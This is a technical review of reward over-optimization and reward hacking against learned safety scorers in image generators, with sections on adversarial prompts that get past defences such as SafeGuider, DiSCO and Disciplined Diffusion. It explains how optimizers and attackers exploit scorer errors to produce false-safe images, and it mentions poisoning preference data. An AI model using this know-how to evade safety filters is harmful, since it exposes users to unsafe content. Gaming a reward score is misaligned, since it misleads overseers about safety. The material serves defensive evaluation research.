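In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $n$ is 16,384. Suppose the weights $w_i$ have an average size of 0.01, and the optimizer moves each number in the starting noise by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds only about 0.0001 to the logit, but together they add about 1.6. An image that started with a 30% chance of being safe, a logit of −0.85, ends at 0.79, or 69%, so the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. A change of 0.01 is small because most of the numbers in the starting noise lie between −2 and 2.

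If the optimizer chose the directions at random, most of the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total would be 0.0001 × √16,384 ≈ 0.013, which moves 30% to about 30.3%. Following the gradient is therefore √n times as effective as moving at random, which is 128 times for these 16,384 numbers and about 905 times for all 819,200 numbers of a 50-step noise trajectory. The same arithmetic explains why Qu and colleagues could reverse nearly all of Q16's correct classifications with tiny pixel changes, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

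The example doesn't show how the picture changes. If the weights respond to blood, the same sum could result from blood fading from the image. The linear approximation also fails over longer distances, and the generator may smooth away a texture that would have fooled the scorer. So exploiting a scorer's errors can take little effort, but experiments are needed to show whether an optimizer does it in practice.

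### Gold and proxy scores in language models

The first careful measurements concerned text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far a developer can optimize a learned score before the results get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the *gold* score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller *proxy* models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

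The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ selection and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. In best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats) and returns to its starting value when $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

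Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves a generator surprisingly little. The KL divergence from the original generator is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 nats for the best of ten, 2.7 for the best of forty and only 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it moved the generator much further in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, the same number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of over-optimization under both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

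Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimization noticeably worse. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what would happen if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent random noise. When both are normally distributed, the share of each gain in the proxy that is real is

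$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the gold score has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, three quarters of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Because the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors cannot have been noise of this simple kind. For a safety score, the same distinction is between a shortfall, where the images are less safe than the score indicates, and a reversal, where further optimization makes them less safe than before.

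*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from fixed pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. SC-DPO trains an image generator on fixed pairs, so it is probably subject to over-optimization too.

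More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. In their mathematical model, a developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, and the average gain in the gold score can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores among possible answers, and $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. Whichever runs out first, the KL budget or the information in the data, sets the limit. Optimizing past that point brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy. The limit grows very slowly with data. Even in the simplest case, $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

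They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that the best gold score grows slowly with $M$.

Image safety scorers often learn from small datasets. Q16's dataset had fewer than 1,700 clearly rated images. The formula doesn't apply directly to Q16, because Q16 uses features that CLIP learned from other data, and Q16's labels are not comparisons. But the formula suggests that a scorer with so few labels can support only a modest amount of optimization.

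### Reward hacking in image generators

Optimizing learned scores for image quality has produced many pictures that score well but look wrong. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows examples from training on the gradient of ImageReward, a model of human preference. The score rose quickly while the images filled with excess detail and fine-grained noise, much like the texture in the example above. In *DiffusionReward* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged photographs of faces, a generator drifted into an artistic style that the reward model happened to score highly. The paper describes this as reaching a high reward by leaving the region of natural images.

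The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the reward model staying fixed while the generator keeps changing during training. This gives the generator many chances to find the reward model's errors, and nothing corrects them.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same generator, a 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. HPS predicts human preference, Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks whether the requested objects are present, and ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model, judges whether the image matches the prompt. The researchers trained the generator on each of these rewards, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together, for about 3,000 steps.

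Each reward mainly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS produced images with glaring colours that were less faithful to the prompt, and the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with one central object and lowered aesthetic quality. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the images stayed oversaturated.

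All four runs also produced the same structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had such faults. They then checked which image each reward model preferred, counting a tie as half correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ties |
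|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% | 0 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward (their remedy) | 80% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Most of these models hardly noticed the faults, so training had little reason to avoid them.

ArtifactReward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, answers "no" when given an image and a question about unrealistic artefacts. Hong and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and used an automatic search to find the wording that made its answers best match the labels on about 200 images. They then added this reward to existing ones and had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rate the resulting images from 0 to 1. Realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when they added the reward to HPS, and from 0.41 to 0.56 when they added it to Grounding DINO. The aesthetic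 rating for HPS fell from 0.61 to 0.55, presumably because the colours became less extreme.

The same ratings make it less clear that the original rewards did damage. GPT-4o rated the untrained generator's realism at only 0.36, lower than even the runs with visible faults. In the larger version of Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, realism did fall from 0.55 before training to 0.47 with HPS and 0.52 with Grounding DINO, though it rose to 0.58 with ORM. A flawed reward may help a weak generator more than it hurts because a weak generator has more room to improve than a better one.

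In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) relied even more heavily on rewards. Their method, R0 (also known as Reward-Instruct), trains a generator to produce images in a few steps by maximizing rewards, without any training images. They first examined two earlier methods that combine a reward with a second objective that keeps the new generator close to the original. They measured the gradients in one of these methods and found that the reward's gradient was so much larger that the second objective had little influence. Published samples from both methods had repeated text or objects in the background. When Luo and colleagues switched the reward to HPS v2.1, a newer version of HPS, both methods collapsed and produced unusable images.

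Luo and colleagues write that hacked images "resemble adversarial attacks on the reward models". They observed this resemblance but did not measure it. It fits the linear example, because training on a reward's gradient follows the same directions that an attacker with access to the gradient would use. The results look different because an attacker usually keeps the changes too small to notice, while training may change the whole picture.

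Their remedy penalizes the squared difference between the generator's new and original weights, varies the sampler's randomness during training, and maximizes several rewards at once. They assume that a good image scores well on every reward, while each reward gives falsely high scores to different images. In their samples, quality improved as they added rewards. Hong and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, because HPS, Grounding DINO and the two combined all missed the structural faults. Adding a second safety scorer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's.

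### Independent checks on safety scores

None of these studies used a safety score as the reward, and a safety score can sometimes be easier to raise legitimately. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) trained a generator on the gradient of an NSFW classifier. For the prompt "swimsuit", the generator had mostly drawn people wearing swimsuits, but after training it drew the garments laid flat. Many malicious prompts have no harmless reading, but "swimsuit" has one that the generator could already draw, so the optimizer could raise the score without exploiting an error in the classifier.

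Peng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on malicious prompts. They had their panel of four vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2) judge the images that Prompt-Noise Optimization produced with Q16 as its target. None of the four was used in the optimization. The figures below are for the 331 hard I2P prompts. For every method except Prompt-Noise Optimization, they used Q16 to select the best of ten images.

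| Method | Unsafe by Q16 | Unsafe by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43% | 31% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9% | 7% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.01 | 12% | 8% |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.02 | 6% | 7% |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.07 | 1% | 5% |

Most of the improvement measured by Q16 also appears in the panel's ratings. With the largest step size, the unsafe share falls by 42 percentage points according to Q16 and by 26 according to the panel. If the optimizer had only been exploiting Q16's errors, the panel's figure should have stayed near 31%.

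The two judges part ways at the safer end of the table. Between the smallest and the largest step size, Q16's figure drops by 11 points and the panel's by three. So the score improves faster than the independent measure, which is the shortfall that Gao and colleagues' noise model predicts. There is no reversal, since the panel's figure keeps falling too. (Step size is only a rough measure of how hard the optimizer pushed, because the smaller steps took more rounds.)

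At the largest step size, the panel flagged about 17 of the 331 images and Q16 flagged about three, so at least 13 or so passed Q16 but not the panel. On 50 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the panel flagged four of the optimized images and Q16 flagged none. The images that only the panel flagged are the most likely in the experiment to be false-safe. The panel may have flagged some of them by mistake, because its models were instructed to be strict and two votes out of four were enough to flag an image.

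The gap may not come from the gradient search. Prompt rewriting shows the same four-point gap, with 5% of images rated unsafe by Q16 and 9% by the panel, although it uses no gradient and involves Q16 only in choosing among ten images. Other defences have much larger gaps in the opposite direction. For SalUn, which fine-tunes the generator to forget unwanted concepts, Q16 classified 72% of the images as unsafe and the panel 22%. SalUn's images also matched their prompts very poorly, with a CLIP score of 13.87, so image damage may have affected Q16's ratings. Because Q16 and the panel can differ by 50 points on one defence, a four-point difference on another is weak evidence that anything exploited Q16.

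Peng and colleagues also swapped the scorer they optimized against and the judge. When they optimized against MHSC, a classifier with separate verdicts for five kinds of harm, the share of unsafe images fell from 43% to 10% according to Q16 and from 31% to 7% according to the panel, neither of which had supplied the gradient. Both are drops of about 77%. The images matched their prompts less closely than when Q16 was the target, with a CLIP score of 22.33 compared with 23.89. They also report a consistent improvement with Q16 as the target and MHSC as the judge.

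The method also reduced the share of images that the panel rated unsafe on newer generators. When Peng and colleagues applied it with Q16 as the target, that share fell from 86% to 17% for SDXL, from 53% to 7% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 27% to 6% for FLUX.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the panel "rules out the possible concern of reward-hacking or overfitting" to Q16. The results make it very unlikely that most of the gain is false, but they can't exclude a smaller number of false-safe images, because the judges may make the same mistakes, and an image that every judge gets wrong counts as safe in every column of the table. Q16 and MHSC both classify CLIP features, so a change that makes one misclassify a harmful image may also work on the other. The vision-language models are more different, but in UnsafeBench some hateful images passed both Q16 and GPT-4V without any optimization.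 The comparison has no human ratings, which would be the obvious check. Peng and colleagues also give the panel's results only as totals, so it is unclear whether nudity, Q16's best-known weakness, accounts for much of the remaining 5%.

In another experiment, they optimized only the noise, and Q16 still rated 20% of the images unsafe. If the generator could reproduce the tiny pixel changes that fool Q16, adjusting 819,200 noise values should have fooled it almost every time. The generator apparently cannot produce most of those pixel patterns, at least while the noise has to look random. The other 80% may not all be false-safe images, since different noise sometimes gives an image that really is safe.

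Other methods need the same kind of check. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, steer flow-matching generators with the gradient of a safety detector. At each step, the detector estimates the probability $g$ that the predicted final image $\bar x$ is unsafe, and the method adds a correction to the generator's velocity:

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar x)}{1-g(\bar x)}$$

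Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), so the correction is strongest early on. It also grows as $g$ approaches 1 and nearly vanishes when the detector is confident that the image is safe. This protects harmless images, but it also leaves unsafe images uncorrected when the detector wrongly scores them as safe. The early predictions are another source of error because each is a blurred average of many possible final images, while safety detectors are normally trained on finished ones.

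With a four-step generator, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell's prompts fell to 15.2%, as measured by NudeNet. If NudeNet also supplied the gradient for the optimization, that figure is weak evidence that the images are safe. Choi and Yoon repeated their tests with other scorers and judges, and report that the method is robust to the choice of either.

Prompt-Noise Optimization provides evidence only about light optimization, because it stops as soon as an image passes Q16's threshold. A search that continued until Q16's probability of safety reached 0.99, or a training run with thousands of updates against the same score, could eventually make the images less safe again. To find where that happens, researchers would have to keep optimizing past the threshold and have people rate the images at intervals, as Gao and colleagues tracked their gold score.

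## Prompts optimized to get past the safety score

An attacker who wants a false-safe image can usually control only the prompt, but can word it in any way and try as often as the service allows.

### What an attacker can control and see

A threat model sets out what an attacker can change and observe. With a hosted service, a user controls the prompt and sometimes the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, and sees only finished images and refusals. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of attacker. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a stronger one, who knows the generator's weights and every detail of the defence but can still act only through the prompt. A service built on an openly available generator should expect such attackers, since anyone can download the generator and study it.

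Someone who runs the generator on their own computer controls everything, including the seed, the weights and whether a separate safety scorer runs.

A visible safety score would help an attacker more than a refusal, which shows only that a particular wording failed, because the score would show whether each new wording came closer to passing. Hiding the score gives limited protection if the service uses a public scorer such as Q16, because the attacker can run that scorer on the images the service returns.

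Attackers who can tamper with training data can corrupt the reward model itself by poisoning its preference data (deliberately mislabeling comparisons), so they need no special prompt.

### How a prompt affects a scorer that never reads it

An image safety scorer receives only the picture. The prompt still matters, because it changes which pictures the generator is likely to make. For a prompt $p$, the chance that an image is unsafe and passes the scorer is

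$$P(\text{false-safe}\mid p) = P(\text{unsafe}\mid p)\times P(\text{accepted}\mid \text{unsafe},\,p)$$

A prompt can raise both factors while the scorer stays exactly the same. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Prompt | Unsafe images | Share of those accepted | False-safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly worded | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Produces harm more reliably | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
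| Also leads to images the scorer misjudges | 90% | 40% | 36% |

The third prompt might ask for a painting if the scorer was trained on photographs, since Qu and colleagues found that a painted style alone made classifiers less accurate. An attacker needs about 69 images from the first prompt for an even chance of getting an unsafe one that is scored as safe, but two images from the third prompt give a 59% chance.

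The prompt also affects steering, because it sets the embedding where the search for a safer image starts. From some starting points, an unsafe image that scores as safe may be closer than one that is actually safe.

### Prompt-Noise Optimization against Ring-A-Bell

Peng and colleagues tested Prompt-Noise Optimization on 50 prompts from Ring-A-Bell's violence subset. They gave every other method ten tries per prompt and used Q16 to select the best image. All the methods below used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

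| Method | Unsafe by Q16 | Unsafe by the panel of vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 56% |
| SafeGen (fine-tuned against sexual content) | 84% | 60% |
| UCE (edits the weights to remove concepts) | 80% | 24% |
| SalUn (fine-tuned to forget concepts) | 100% | 26% |
| Negative prompt | 40% | 36% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 12% | 32% |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization | 0% | 8% |

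SafeGen's poor result is unsurprising, because its developers built it to suppress sexual content and these prompts concern violence. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more useful comparison. On the hard I2P prompts, the panel rated 7% of Safe Latent Diffusion's images unsafe, against 5% for Prompt-Noise Optimization. On Ring-A-Bell the figures are 32% and 8%, so the adversarial prompts were far more effective against Safe Latent Diffusion. One likely reason is that Prompt-Noise Optimization responds to the image the generator produced, so it doesn't need a readable prompt.

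Fifty prompts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the true rate of unsafe images were nearly 6%, about one in twenty tests of this size would produce none. The panel's four unsafe images out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

The choice of prompts also favours the defence. Peng and colleagues reused an existing list, so nobody had optimized the prompts against Prompt-Noise Optimization or Q16. They also tested only violence, which Q16 recognizes better than nudity, so the result provides little evidence about adversarial prompts for nudity.

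### Why reused prompts understate the risk

A fixed list of old prompts is an easier test than a real attacker, who can try prompts on the new system and needs only one that works. Suppose one candidate prompt in a thousand gets past a defence. A list of 50 unrelated prompts would contain a successful one only about 5% of the time, so the defence would usually look perfect. An attacker who tried 5,000 candidates would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. A guided search would normally need far fewer tries.

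Old prompts can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) ran four published lists of nudity prompts on several systems. UnlearnDiffAtk targets generators trained to forget a concept, and P4D targets generators with safety measures. ESD and RECE are defences that remove concepts by changing the generator's weights. The table shows the share of prompts whose image NudeNet flagged, before the researchers added their own defence.

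| System | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | 89.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 34.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, no defence | 45.3% | 16.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 72.6% | 30.9% | 52.5% | 6.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SAFREE | 52.6% | 22.2% | 33.6% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with RECE | 3.2% | 11.1% | 32.0% | 4.4% |
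| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD | 23.2% | 14.8% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

MMA's prompts succeed 76.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3, although neither has a defence. The newer generator may be safer by default, or the prompts may not transfer to its different text encoders. A developer who tested a new defence on Stable Diffusion 3 with these prompts could report a low attack success rate even if the defence did nothing.

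The ranking of defences also depends on which list of attack prompts is used. RECE stops nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but lets through almost a third of MMA's, while ESD does much worse than RECE on Ring-A-Bell and much better on MMA. Because an attacker can use whichever attack works best, a defence's worst result is a better guide to its robustness than its average, though even the worst result covers only known attacks.

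Figures from different papers can be much further apart. Qi and colleagues also ran prompts from P4D on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and judged the images with NudeNet. They report success rates of 87.22% with no defence, 91.25% with Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting and 77.92% with ESD. The corresponding rates in *DiSCO* are 34.1%, 6.7% and 2.7%. The two teams may have used different selections of prompts or different NudeNet settings, and Qi and colleagues generated three images per prompt when testing the defences that change the generator. A success rate on a named list of prompts therefore means little unless the paper also gives the rate without a defence.

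### DiSCO: adding words until the image is safe

DiSCO, the defence in the same paper, acts only after a system has produced an unsafe image. It adds a short suffix to the prompt and generates a new image. The operator needs no access to the generator's internals, so a company that builds on someone else's image service could use DiSCO.

For each system, three annotators label images that the system made from ordinary I2P prompts, and the researchers keep 25 safe and 25 unsafe ones as references. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then proposes suffixes one token at a time. DiSCO generates a rough image for each candidate, compares its CLIP features with eight references of each kind, and computes

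$$J = \tfrac12\,(\text{mean similarity to safe references}) - \tfrac12\,(\text{mean similarity to unsafe references})$$

An image with similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 scores 0.025, and one with 0.62 and 0.50 scores 0.06. DiSCO keeps the four best candidates at each step. After twelve tokens and 180 rough images, it generates the final image from the best prompt. $J$ serves here as a safety reward model based on only 50 labelled images.

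DiSCO lowered the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8% across four attacks and eight systems, four of which already had defences. It helped least in the case with the highest initial success rate, Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without another defence, where the rate fell only from 89.5% to 73.7%. Adding DiSCO to RECE lowered the average success rate over the four attacks from 12.7% to 4.0%.

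Zhang and colleagues write that the guided search, and not merely the added text, produces these gains. Their comparison supports only part of that claim. They took 340 prompts that had all given unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With a random suffix, 73.2% of the new images were unsafe, compared with 63.1% with the suffix DiSCO chose. Nearly three quarters of the reduction therefore came from adding any text at all. The search helps more on some attacks. For P4D, 51.0% of images were unsafe with random suffixes and 38.0% with DiSCO's. A longer suffix of 32 tokens lowered the overall share to 56.5% but took 2.8 times as much computation.

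NudeNet both selects the images to repair and scores the results. If it misses an unsafe image at the start, that image never enters the search and counts as safe both before and after repair. However, the search is guided by the human-labelled references rather than NudeNet's score, so it cannot directly exploit NudeNet's errors.

The search can over-optimize too. It occasionally adds words for something very common in the training images, such as the Minions cartoon characters, which then dominate the picture. The resulting image is safe but has little to do with the request. The search is also slow, taking about 72 seconds per flagged prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about two minutes with FLUX, though prompts that pass the first check avoid this delay.

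All the attack prompts in the main test came from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stress test with APT, an attack in which a language model adds readable text to a prompt to make the image more explicit. On the sexual category of I2P, APT raised the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 24.5% to 38.5%, and DiSCO then reduced it to 12.9%. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, APT raised the share from 12.3% to 26.3%, and DiSCO reduced it to 13.6%.

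They applied DiSCO to prompts that APT had already finished optimizing, so the attack never took DiSCO's response into account. The test was therefore not adaptive, although they describe APT as approximating an attacker that competes with DiSCO. DiSCO would also act after the attacker in real use, which is an advantage, but an attacker who knew about DiSCO could still look for prompts that remain harmful with the suffix added.

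### SafeGuider: judging the prompt before generation

SafeGuider scores the prompt's embedding instead of the image. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the marker's embedding summarizes the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues found that these embeddings form separate clusters for harmless and adversarial prompts. They trained a small three-layer network, called the recognizer, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, using most of a set of 9,275 harmless and 10,585 adversarial prompts.

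If the recognizer's safety score is above 0.5, generation continues as usual. Otherwise, SafeGuider searches for a shorter version of the prompt, removing tokens until the safety score is at least 0.8 while keeping its embedding's similarity to the original above 0.5. It then generates an image from the shortened prompt instead of refusing the request.

SafeGuider's reported attack success rate is at most 5.48% on any list, including four not used in training. The same tables count unsafe images for defences that change the generator, but for SafeGuider they count prompts that the recognizer fails to flag. A prompt that SafeGuider flags and shortens therefore counts as a failed attack even if the shortened prompt produces an unsafe image.

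SafeGuider performs less well when measured by the images it produces. On P4D, its recognizer missed only 0.46% of the prompts, but SafeGuider removed 82.57% of the nude body parts that NudeNet had found without a defence, leaving about 17%. Across all the lists, it removed between 81.71% and 93.32%. An image safety scorer placed after SafeGuider could catch some of what remains.

The recognizer's accuracy may also depend partly on writing style. Its harmless examples are plain captions from two photograph collections, and it wrongly flagged only 0.15% and 0.70% of the captions in the tests. Many I2P prompts, however, list artists and rendering styles. The test counts every I2P prompt as an attack, and the recognizer flagged about 95% of those in the sexual category and 98.6% of the others. Yet Schramowski and colleagues' classifiers had flagged only 39% of the images generated from I2P prompts.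 Qi and colleagues could check whether the recognizer responds to harm or to style by testing it on harmless prompts written like those in I2P.

### Disciplined Diffusion: avoiding a clear refusal

If a service refuses bad prompts outright, every refusal helps an attacker find the filter's boundary. Disciplined Diffusion is designed to withhold that feedback by returning an image in which only the harmful region has changed.

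The filter first compares the prompt with two groups of stored examples, harmful and harmless. A small network adjusts the CLIP embeddings so that the groups lie further apart, and the system finds the 11 examples in each group that are nearest to the prompt. A second network turns the prompt's distances from the two groups into a safety score. Comparing whole groups should make the filter harder to fool than checking similarity to one forbidden concept, because a prompt must resemble harmless prompts in general to pass.

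For a flagged prompt, the system generates an image without showing it to the user. It divides the latent into patches, adds noise to each patch in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to the harmful examples drops. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.22 when one patch changes, that patch probably contains something harmful. The system then blurs the patches that caused the largest drops.

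*Disciplined Diffusion* reports a nudity removal rate of 96.7% on the sexual category of I2P and between 98.4% and 99.7% on three other sets of prompts. This rate is the reduction in nude body parts detected by NudeNet, not an attack success rate. The closest measure to that is the share of adversarial prompts whose images Stable Diffusion's safety checker still flagged as harmful, which ranged from 14% to 20% at the chosen threshold. The results from NudeNet and the safety checker may differ because blurring a body part can hide it from NudeNet while the image as a whole remains sexual.

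Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the full system had a removal rate of 99.5% on one set of SneakyPrompt's prompts, but 92.8% in a later experiment on what appears to be the same set. In that experiment, a version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity, although the filter reportedly flags about 99% of these prompts. Blurring alone also could not produce the sample images, which the paper describes as new, fully clothed compositions without blur.

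The paper presents SneakyPrompt's prompts as a test against adaptive attackers, but it reuses prompts that earlier researchers had released. Those prompts cannot test the paper's main idea, that attackers make less progress without refusals. Testing it would require an attacker who interacts with the system and responds to its outputs. Such an attacker might treat a blurred patch as a sign that the filter had acted, and would then learn much of what a refusal reveals.

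### Tests aimed at the defence itself

Qi and colleagues did run adaptive tests of SafeGuider. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence, and they used a stricter measure than in their main results:

$$\text{adaptive success} = (\text{share of prompts that pass the recognizer}) \times (\text{share of those that give an unsafe image})$$

If 20% of prompts pass and 30% of those produce unsafe images, the success rate is 6%. The share of unsafe images matters because a prompt altered to look harmless to the recognizer may also stop producing them. P4D's prompts had a success rate of 87.22% without SafeGuider and 0.46% with it.

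The first adaptive attack made a fixed change to the prompts, borrowed from attacks on language models and aimed at the end marker that the recognizer uses. Its success rate was 0.46%. Qi and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion's text encoder still gathers the prompt's meaning at the final marker, so the change didn't hide that meaning from the recognizer. This result provides little evidence about attackers who search for wording that gets past the recognizer and still produces harmful images, which Qi and colleagues treated as a separate and more demanding test.

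Few of the defences covered here have been tested adaptively, with attacks optimized against the defence itself. Han and Lee ran such a test on their trained policy, but their attacker also controlled the latent. The published tests of Prompt-Noise Optimization, DiSCO and Disciplined Diffusion use prompts that had not been optimized against those defences.

Computing time may be one reason, since researchers testing DiSCO adaptively would have to run its search for every prompt the attack tries, at over a minute each. A thousand tries against Stable Diffusion 1.4 would take about 20 hours on one processor. Real attackers would face the same delay, and a service could slow them further by limiting how many flagged prompts each account may submit. But a slow defence only lengthens the search for a successful prompt, and people can share the prompt once it is found.

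## Keeping outputs close to the original model's distribution

Defenders often restrain their own optimizer with *distribution-keeping regularization*, a penalty that grows as the optimized images, or the noise used to generate them, depart from the reference distribution. Developers have applied it to the noise, to the images and to the generator during training. The penalty helps against over-optimization by discouraging images that the unmodified generator would rarely produce. However, a malicious prompt makes harmful images common in the reference distribution, so keeping outputs close to it can work against safety.

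### Penalizing noise that does not look random

*Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which uses the gradient of a reward to adjust the entire noise trajectory while leaving the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. Prompt-Noise Optimization extends DNO by also adjusting the prompt embedding.

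Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward model is poorly trained, and the optimized images score well although they hardly differ from ordinary outputs. In the second, the optimized images are ones the generator would not normally produce. Tang and colleagues address only the second. A false-safe image can be of either kind, since a scorer may give an ordinary image the wrong score.

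To show the second kind, they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck while rewarding average pixel brightness. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. They attribute such failures to unusual noise. During training, the network receives only Gaussian noise, and a vector of 16,384 Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length close to 128. An optimizer can reach noise that almost never occurs, such as a vector of zeros, and the network's predictions for it may be badly wrong.

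Their penalty tests whether the noise looks random. It divides the $n$ numbers into $m$ groups of $k$ and computes two quantities. $M_1$ is the length of the average group, and $M_2$ is the distance between the groups' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. Both are close to 0 for ordinary noise. Two standard inequalities then limit how likely such values are:

$$p_1 = \min\left\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\right\}$$

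$$p_2 = \min\left\{2e^{-\frac{m}{2}\left(\max\{\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}\right)^2},\,1\right\}$$

(The paper prints the outer minimum as a maximum, evidently by mistake.) The optimizer maximizes the reward plus a weighted sum of the two logarithms, averaged over random reorderings $\Pi$ of the noise:

$$r(x_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\left[\ln p_1 + \ln p_2\right]$$

Tang and colleagues recommend grouping the noise values in pairs. With the 819,200 numbers of a 50-step trajectory grouped this way, both logarithms are 0 for ordinary noise, so there is no penalty. Adding 0.01 to every number lowers $\ln p_1$ to about −20. Prompt-Noise Optimization gives this penalty a weight of 1, and its safety loss never exceeds 5, so the shift would increase the penalty by far more than it could reduce the safety loss. Setting every number to zero would produce a penalty of about 35,000.

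Suppose the optimizer raises half of the numbers by 0.01 and lowers the other half by the same amount. The mean stays the same, the average square rises by only 0.0001, and both logarithms remain 0. In the earlier example of a scorer's many tiny errors, this kind of change turned an unsafe verdict into a safe one. The noise penalty therefore keeps the generator working properly but doesn't prevent small coordinated changes that exploit the scorer. The random reorderings also weaken the test, because they mostly reduce it to checking the overall mean and spread of the numbers. Noise arranged in an artificial pattern can pass if its values have the right spread.

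The penalty helps in its own domain. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random seeds, rewarding brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. The penalty slowed the optimization slightly but kept the images closer to their prompts, even among images with nearly the same reward. Stopping the unpenalized search early did not fully reproduce this benefit. When the reward was the Aesthetic Score, a learned measure of how attractive an image is, the penalty kept two other preference scores from falling.

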